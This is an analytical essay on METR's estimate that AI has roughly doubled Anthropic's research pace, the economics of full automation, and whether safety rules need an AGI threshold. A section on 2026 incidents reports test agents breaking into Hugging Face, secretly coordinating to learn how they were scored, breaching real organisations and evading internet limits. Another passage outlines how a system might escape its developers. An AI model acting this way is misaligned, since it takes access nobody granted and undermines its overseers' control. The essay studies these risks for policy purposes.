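METR placed staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to late October 2026, to measure the overall speed of progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. It relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

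METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Staff said AI was mostly assisting human researchers, with some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

The estimate includes several models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reflect a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the pace of progress. Outsiders who track only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

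Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The index also uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known site, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. Including every developer's models gave 1.4 times the old rate.

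METR saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, computing or data that would stop progress within a year. It wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so nobody outside can check that part of the argument. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to know exactly how much.

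Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace of AI development. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the company's public risk report in August to have understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. The confidence interval runs from well below 2 to well above it, so the benchmark scores alone can't show whether the pace has doubled.

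### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra argues that if the pace of overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Suppose better software and more computing each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing keeps growing at the same rate, software has to contribute three units a year for the total to rise from two to four. To allow for uncertainty, she assumes that software progress is two to three times as fast as before.

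Software progress depends on experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two have equal weight, doubling the pace without extra experiments takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Since ideas have also become harder to find, Cotra guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive.

In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model put the figure at about 12, roughly twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. Cotra's figure also depends on the equal weights. If researchers' work had a weight of only a third, the same reasoning would give 8 to 27 times, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

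The polls are also relevant to the 15% condition. A doubling of research effort would meet it if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But the staff were estimating their own productivity, and experiments didn't necessarily speed up when the staff did. The polls make it more plausible that Anthropic is near the threshold, but they don't show that Anthropic has crossed it.

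Tom Davidson studies intelligence explosions at the research organisation Forethought. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he writes that he has become much more confident that AI will fully automate AI research soon, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

Davidson divides the loop into three stages. In the first, better models supply more research labour, and this stage now looks much stronger than he had thought. In the second, extra labour has to produce more research even if computing power doesn't grow. The pace has doubled, which rules out the view that a lack of computing power would block any large speed-up, but he thinks it could still become the bottleneck later. In the third, more research has to produce better models. Some of the recent gains may have come because new training methods made progress easier, which would be slight evidence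 that this stage is stronger too. He still thinks an explosion is far from inevitable.

Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The formula shows how heavily this result depends on compounding. Loops slightly above and slightly below the threshold can produce nearly the same progress for the first year or two.

### Short tasks in real offices

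Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work that staff give to AI. That work is messier than benchmark tasks, and AI can complete only much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend predicted.

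This is good evidence against using benchmark time horizons to predict when AI will replace a researcher. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, because Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, which he says the company hasn't released in the same detail. METR's claim is also limited to well-specified tasks. Naam and METR could both be right if AI is improving very quickly at work a computer can check and more slowly at everything else.

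Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR and concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Data like Naam's, collected at Anthropic over the same months as the index scores, would show whether the acceleration extends to messy work.

### Where researchers stand

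In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, published a paper on the intelligence explosion with co-authors including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Concern about the subject is therefore now shared by critics of the AI companies and people who work at them. Clark had earlier given a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. His forecast is only about automation, so it could come true even if the successor took longer to build than the system before it.

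Paul Christiano goes further in his November lectures. In the version he published with Wiblin, he says systems far more capable than today's could exist within six to 12 months. He also sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people couldn't stop them.

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. This is only his opinion, since he says no model or set of past cases can be used to calculate such a number. He also thinks AI developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight to stop later if necessary. His argument requires AI to be good at research and at gaining power, but neither ability has to arrive at the same time as AGI.

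Ege Erdil, who has studied how research effort turns into new ideas, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Both consider an explosion a serious possibility. Their estimates are closer than they may sound, because evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would move someone from 20% to 50%.

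To score the two forecasts, judges would need to agree on what counts as an explosion. They can't wait for A to become infinite. One possible rule would require software efficiency to double several times in a row, each time faster than the last, while the growth of computing power doesn't speed up. Only the companies have the data to apply that rule.

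## Whether the economy changes abruptly when AI can do all tasks

Faster AI research would affect most people by changing what firms can produce and what they pay their staff. Economic theory gives a reason to expect a threshold in the economy even if AI never speeds up its own development. The supply of people limits output as long as any essential task needs a person, and that limit disappears once machines can do every task.

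### The last tenth of a job

If an analyst needs ten hours to write a report, automating the first 90% of the work saves nine hours per report and raises her output in ten hours from one report to ten. Automating the next 9% saves only another 54 minutes per report but raises her output from ten reports to 100. This is why defenders of the AGI threshold care so much about the last few tasks.

This calculation assumes that the analyst spends all the saved time on the remaining work, that the AI costs nothing to run, and that somebody wants 100 reports. Economists who model the whole economy drop one or more of these assumptions, which can move the threshold or eliminate it.

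### Weak links

A restaurant with unlimited free cooking can still serve only as many tables as its waiters can manage. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links". How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti mainly use a σ of 0.3, and every task is essential when σ is below 1.

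If AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is those tasks' share of total costs. The table compares this with the analyst's output.

| Share automated | Analyst's output | Economy's output when σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times |
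| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti suppose that this work accounts for a third of GDP, and find that infinite productivity at all of it would raise GDP by less than 20%. But their calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If physical work accounts for another third of GDP, and the displaced workers double the workforce there and do the jobs equally well, the same model gives a very large but finite gain of about 48%.

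The result is sensitive to σ. When σ is 0.75, automating cognitive work more than triples GDP even if the displaced workers stay idle. One reason to think σ is low is that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War without any acceleration in economic growth, as Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If automation continues much as it has in US private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could have infinite income, but in the model growth keeps speeding up until something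 the model leaves out limits it.

These dates are based on weak measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks US industries had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

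Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect much smaller effects than AI researchers and company leaders do. Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones and Tonetti in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts the general approach but expects automation to happen sooner than they do, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

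Weak links may also delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that nearly all of the economy's links must improve before growth takes off, while an attacker could do great harm by using AI to break one link, such as the financial system.

### When machines can build machines

Aghion, Jones and Jones show that an economy can come very close to full automation without changing dramatically. In one of their simulations, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and the owners of machines receive only about a third of national income, even as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%.

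This happens because of what economists call Baumol's cost disease. When machines make a product cheaply, its price falls and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Televisions have become much cheaper, for example, while a haircut still takes a hairdresser about as long as it did 50 years ago. Spending shifts towards whatever still needs people, so slow progress there slows growth across the whole economy.

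At full automation, economic growth stops depending on the number of workers. Today, a firm that doubles its machines gets less than double the output, because it has the same number of people to run them. If machines can run without people, doubling them doubles output, including the output of new machines. Growth then depends on how much the economy invests and how productive the machines are.

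*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives an example in which machines produce output worth half their value each year and lose a tenth of their value to wear. With ordinary assumptions about saving, a fully automated economy grows by 18% a year. If the machines also keep improving, the growth rate keeps rising.

Growth can instead slow if AI does nearly all tasks but not every one. Jones and Tonetti expect that if 5% of tasks always need people, growth will eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

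A threshold at exactly 100% requires σ to be below 1. Aghion and his co-authors find that when σ equals 1, growth can explode once firms have automated enough tasks, even if people still do the rest. AI that did only cognitive work could also make growth explode if it kept finding ways to make physical work more productive. They doubt that it could raise that productivity without limit, because some physical processes have hard limits. For example, a power station that burns fuel can't turn all the heat into electricity, however intelligent its designer.

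### Wages can fall before the last task

Korinek and Suh find a different threshold, which comes before full automation and affects wages. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can, and allow for a limited supply of machines.

Suppose machines have ten times the working capacity of all people. If every task needs the same amount of work, people have the capacity to do one task in eleven. Until machines can do the other 91% of tasks, people are scarce and earn more than machines do for the same work. Beyond that point, there are more people than needed for the tasks only people can do, and the remaining people have to compete with machines.

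In their example with these numbers and σ at 0.2, wages rise quickly until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85%, and most of the income goes to the owners of machines. Output reaches its maximum when machines can do 91% of tasks. Automating the last 9% adds nothing, because the economy has no spare machines to do that work better than people. The last tasks mattered most in the analyst's case only because AI was free and unlimited.

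This threshold comes later when there are more machines. If machines have 100 times the capacity of the workforce, it comes when AI can do 99% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on how fast AI learns new tasks compared with how fast firms build machines. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Keep rising |
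| AI can do every task within 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| AI can do every task within five years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about three years |
| AI quickly takes over many tasks, but a long tail remains | Grows as firms build more machines | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

Whether wages keep rising depends mainly on whether people run out of tasks that AI can't do. If some tasks are always too complex for machines, wages can rise forever, as long as AI doesn't automate the remaining tasks too quickly. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the limit is about 18% of the remaining tasks a year, and wages grow fastest at about 9%. If there is a most complex task that people can do, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse, however much people save.

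Even that collapse may be temporary. If automated research keeps making machines more productive, the pay of workers who compete with them also rises, though these workers' share of total income still shrinks.

These models treat workers as interchangeable. In a version where skills differ, the least skilled workers lose their advantage first, while a shrinking group at the top earns more and more. A country could then cross a separate threshold for each kind of worker without a general collapse in wages in any single year.

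### Scarce chips, land and energy

Even if AI abruptly became able to do all tasks, the economy could change more slowly, because it could take years to make enough chips to run AGI everywhere. Korinek and Suh show that when AI suddenly becomes able to do a new set of tasks, people keep doing them at first because the computers needed to replace them haven't been built. Wages fall as firms add computing, and can recover once machines have taken over all of those tasks and workers have moved to others.

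*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives figures that suggest how large the shortage could be. It cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. If AI needed as much computing as a brain, those computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Even if computing capacity has grown a hundredfold since then, it could replace at most ten million of the world's billions of workers. AI could replace more people if it needed less computing than a brain.

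Firms can build more chips, but they can't make more land or minerals. If such fixed resources account for 10% of output, doubling both machines and workers raises output by only about 87%. Each further doubling of machines lowers investors' return, and without other technical progress, growth eventually stops. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people are no longer scarcer than machines, even though some tasks still require them. Scarce land can therefore prevent a growth explosion while making a fall in wages more likely.

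### Work that people want from people

Someone may want a human priest even if a machine could give the same sermon. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps for people "nostalgic jobs", and count judges and lawmakers among them. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing after AI can do every task.

A government could also protect wages by limiting automation. In the 20-year scenario, the policy that raises wages fastest starts limiting automation only in year 14. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses almost all the output it could have produced.

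Restrepo doubts that demand for a human touch will protect many jobs. He asks whether parents would refuse to take a sick child to a much better AI doctor because it wasn't human. In his model, any preference for people only increases the computing AI needs to make up for it.

He also separates work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy, from work it doesn't, which may include hospitality and the arts. AI eventually does all of the first kind but may leave some of the second to people, because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports this as a prediction that AGI won't automate most human work.

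Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, but labour's share of national income to fall towards zero. A worker's pay is limited by the cost of the computing that could replace them. If that computing costs $30,000 a year for a waiter, no restaurant has to pay a waiter more, however rich everyone else becomes. Restrepo also finds that growth does not explode, even when AI does all the science. Output grows at the same rate as computing power, so a sudden change in growth would require a sudden change in the supply of computing.

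### What partial automation has done so far

Programming is the clearest example of how a large gain on one task can lead to a smaller gain in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete lines of code led developers to save 40% more changes. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

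If the 180% gain means that people write code 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else has changed, a 30% rise in releases implies that writing code was about 36% of the work of a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. But better AI could take over some of the testing and decisions that make up the rest of the work.

The study's estimate of the elasticity between AI and human effort is 0.25, close to the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. This supports the weak-links view for today's programmers. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do the whole job, because the estimate comes from a period when people still had to do part of it.

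Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. People have only so many hours to spend on apps, so demand may be the bottleneck here. An earlier paper, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), found a similar gap between activity and output. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6%.

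Figures for the wider economy are less precise. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. These surveys count a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. In August 2026, the consultancy McKinsey reported that AI had some effect on profit at 37% of companies, about the same share as a year earlier. The effects could have grown within those companies without changing that share, and competition may have led companies to pass some of the gains to customers through lower prices.

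Young people's employment may be an early sign of larger effects. In August, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They don't claim that AI has put workers in general out of jobs, and their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

AI isn't the only possible cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Firms that cut costs often stop hiring beginners before they dismiss experienced staff, and many beginners' jobs at technology companies are highly exposed to AI. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of cost cutting, but even if AI caused a gap, it could have done so through ordinary automation of particular tasks.

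Slow adoption fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations, but it doesn't rule out a later threshold. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on private business, an economy that will eventually automate everything and one that never will are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. We therefore can't tell from 2026 figures on growth, adoption and employment which kind of economy we live in, but those figures are evidence against the claim that AI has already removed most of the weak links.

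A more useful test would be to follow firms that remove the last human step from a process. If their output rises far more than it did when they automated earlier steps, the last tasks matter as much as the analyst's example suggests. If it barely changes, something else was limiting output, such as a shortage of machines or customers. Labour's share of national income is a less reliable sign because it can fall for other reasons. Capital's share of US business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, when most firms had hardly begun to use generative AI.

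## Whether risk assessment needs an AGI threshold

Economists can wait to see whether growth and wages change, but people responsible for safety have to decide in advance what will make them act. One option is to act when AGI arrives. OpenAI and Microsoft kept AGI as a trigger in a multibillion-dollar contract for almost seven years.

### A contract that depended on AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes a clause under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI arrived. OpenAI gave a narrower explanation, quoted by VentureBeat, in which Microsoft's licences excluded an AGI system but covered the technology that came before it. The clause was originally meant to keep such a powerful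 technology out of commercial use, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder.

The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. OpenAI gave the six members of its non-profit board the job of judging whether a system met that definition.

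In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would need systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the work-based definition. The test required only the ability to generate profit, so it may not have been much easier to verify than generality. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so someone might have had to forecast what a system could earn before it had earned anything.

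Microsoft and OpenAI also had opposite interests in whether AGI had been reached. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, because OpenAI alone could decide and might use that power to change the terms. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any such declaration.

They also made the panel's answer matter less. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The rights to research methods would end in 2030 even if the panel had not confirmed AGI by then.

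A panel can settle a dispute without making the definition clearer. Suppose the revenue share were worth $5 billion a year. If reasonable experts disagreed by three years about when AGI had arrived, $15 billion could depend on who was on the panel.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition and the process hadn't changed. On 27 April, they replaced the clause with fixed dates. Microsoft announced the new terms without mentioning AGI. Its licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will share revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the clause no longer applies.

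This is good evidence that AGI was a poor trigger for a contract. Both companies knew more about the technology than almost anyone else and had a strong interest in finding a test that worked. They tried a definition, a sum of money and a panel, and then switched to fixed dates.

But OpenAI and Microsoft also had commercial reasons to renegotiate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break their contract. Directions on Microsoft (2026) adds that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and no longer has to pay OpenAI 20% of its own sales of OpenAI's models.

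Removing the clause also doesn't show that either company thought AGI was meaningless or far away, since expecting it soon would have given them even more reason to remove a clause that could disrupt their business. Just over four months later, Greg Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. A formal declaration under the October 2025 terms would have gone to the panel, with revenue at stake, but with the clause gone he could give a personal opinion and let users decide.

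### Levels for each hazard

AI companies usually decide on safeguards by testing for particular dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model reached the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the Critical level if it could open new ones. OpenAI required safeguards before releasing a High model, and required them during development as well for a Critical one.

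In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. It gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests. OpenAI restricted the model because of what it could do to computer systems, and would have had the same reason to do so if Brockman had thought AGI was ten years away.

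Anthropic assesses whether a model can help with known chemical and biological weapons separately from whether it can help with novel ones. A model might help an attacker follow methods that experts already understand but be unable to contribute to a weapon that nobody has made. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Nobody could have determined which of these dangers to prepare for just from knowing whether Mythos 5 was AGI.

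Hazard levels can be vague too. In August 2026, before reaching a verdict on Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it tightened its internal controls. A company can act on such doubt because it knows which safeguards the level requires. If it couldn't rule out AGI, it would still have to ask what the system might do in order to choose safeguards.

The White House and six technology companies also named particular hazards in the voluntary accord they signed on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks: internal controls, a company team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems in ways nobody intended. But the accord doesn't set a common testing method, so two companies could test similar models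 and reach different conclusions about the danger.

### Computing, revenue and the law

Lawmakers have mostly chosen thresholds that officials can check without testing a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

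A common estimate of the calculations used in training is

6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 6 × 10²⁴, below both limits. A later version with 405 billion weights used about 4 × 10²⁵, which is above the European limit but below California's.

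A developer can do this calculation before training begins, so the law can apply before the model exists. But the amount of computing used to train a model doesn't measure what the model can do. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers will be able to match today's models with a tenth of the computing in just over two years. A model could then fall below California's limit while being as dangerous as one that is above it today. The European Commission can partly correct for this by designating a model on other grounds.

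Revenue is even easier to check, and a revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance. But a small firm could build a dangerous model, perhaps by copying methods a larger firm has published.

The US Congress has written AGI into law without defining it. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee for the Department of Defense. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law that December, created a similar body but called it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The relevant section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), mentions artificial general intelligence four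 times but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who write about AI law, count the committee among the act's most notable AI provisions. The committee, whose members include the deputy defence secretary and senior officers from each service, must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It has to plan for any AI more advanced than existing systems, so it can do most of its work without deciding what AGI is. Leaving AGI undefined could cause more trouble when the committee assesses whether a rival country is pursuing it, because two analysts with the same intelligence reports could reach different conclusions if they had different systems in mind.

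None of these four laws defines AGI. For now they don't need to, because none imposes a duty or penalty that begins when AGI arrives.

### When systems under test got out

Several incidents in 2026 bear on whether AI could pose serious risks before AGI. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they had exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Their main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, an OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and said within days that it would pause other training of its most capable models.

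OpenAI hadn't claimed to have AGI in July, and few people would have called these models AGI. But the models got into the computers of real organisations, and the danger was serious enough that companies interrupted their own work. A government that planned to regulate AI only after AGI arrived would have had no rules ready.

A defender of the threshold could fairly reply that none of the incidents was a catastrophe and that people regained control. The worst risks may still need a far more capable system, and we can't infer from a few break-ins how capable it would have to be. The definition of AGI also determines whether the attack on Hugging Face came before or after it. The attack came after AGI by the standard of Chen and his colleagues, who argued in February that AI already had human-level intelligence.

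The incidents also provide evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a system's power depends largely on what people let it do. People had given the OpenAI agents tools, computers and the task of breaking into things. At Anthropic, people made mistakes in setting up the tests that gave the models a route to real targets, so more careful engineers could probably have prevented the breaches.

The attack on Hugging Face supports this claim less well, because the agents had the skill to take access to the company's systems that nobody had given them. People had decided how much power the agents started with, and they later regained control by containing them, but in between the agents' own ability helped determine how far they got. A laboratory that relies on permissions therefore has to know how good a model is at getting around them. A hacking test can measure that more directly than a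 test for AGI.

### What a list of hazards can miss

The best reason to keep a general threshold is that a list of hazards protects people only from dangers its writers thought of, and those writers can later remove a real one. In 2025, for example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies. If persuasion turns out to be a severe risk, the framework's tests for hacking and weapons won't detect it.

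Loss of control is especially hard to test for in this way because it may depend on many abilities at once. To escape its developers for good, a system might have to plan over months, hide its plans, find computers to run on and persuade people to help. Suppose it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of these four things, and the chances are independent. It would succeed at all four about 6% of the time:

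0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

If each chance rose to 80%, it would succeed at all four about 41% of the time. A company that set a warning level of 90% for every ability would get no warning, even though the overall danger had grown more than sixfold.

A measure of general ability could reveal this kind of broad improvement, but the threshold needn't be AGI. A milestone as late as Cotra's self-sufficient AI would come long after the first safeguards were needed. A company could agree to an open-ended safety review whenever a model scored, for example, five points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the last model reviewed. The number would be arbitrary, as a speed limit is. Reviewers could then look for dangers that nobody had listed, without first agreeing that the model was as intelligent as a person.

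Human ability does matter for oversight, because people often check an AI system's work by understanding it, which becomes harder when the system surpasses them. But the relevant comparison is with the people doing the checking, who may be much better at their subject than the average adult, and a system can surpass them in one field long before another. A system may already have surpassed its checkers with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A computer could check that proof before people understood it, but most plans for running a company or a power grid have no such independent check.

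The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models combines several of these approaches. Developers that have signed the code must assess any of their models that count as posing systemic risk, usually because of the amount of computing used to train them. To avoid overlooking known dangers, they must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also look for risks that aren't on the list.

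### AGI levels as a planning tool

Google DeepMind gives AGI a different role in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. The paper plans for safeguards that will eventually have to handle Exceptional AGI, the 99th-percentile level in Morris and colleagues' grid. Researchers are meant to begin work on them before such a system exists.

Shah and colleagues divide the risks into four groups. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. The other two groups are honest mistakes by an AI and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems even if none of them is at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment because a developer's technical work can help most with those.

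To counter misuse, the paper proposes testing models for specific dangerous abilities and restricting access to those that have them. So even a plan for AGI uses hazard tests to decide when many of its safeguards should apply. A list of dangerous abilities works less well for misalignment, because developers may have to supervise a system that is better than they are at the task. The paper suggests using AI to help people judge the system's work, and using monitoring and security to limit the damage if a model has the wrong goals.

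The plan also assumes that AI ability won't jump greatly without a similarly large increase in computing or research effort. If that is true, developers can test and improve safeguards on weaker systems before Exceptional AGI arrives. If Byrnes is right that a small team could go from an apparently useless system to superintelligence within two years, developers would have far less time to do this. The plan therefore depends more on progress being fairly smooth than on anyone identifying exactly when AGI arrives.

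### Superintelligence in place of AGI

Many people who worry about losing control of AI now prefer to talk about superintelligence rather than AGI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

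For these campaigners, superintelligence is a better target than AGI. Some people think AGI already exists, so a proposal to ban it would start an argument about whether the ban covered products already on sale. It is also easier to see why people might lose control of a system that can outthink all of them than of one as capable as a typical adult.

But a ban has to take effect before anyone builds the system, so regulators would need a sign that a company was getting close. They might use the amount of computing used in training or the share of AI research done by AI, and would again have to choose a limit. The statement describes the outcome its signatories want to avoid, but doesn't specify what inspectors would measure to decide when to stop a training run.

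The US government has since given the word a much broader meaning. By 23 September 2026, Donald Trump was promoting "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. On 29 September, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to use the new name instead of "artificial intelligence".

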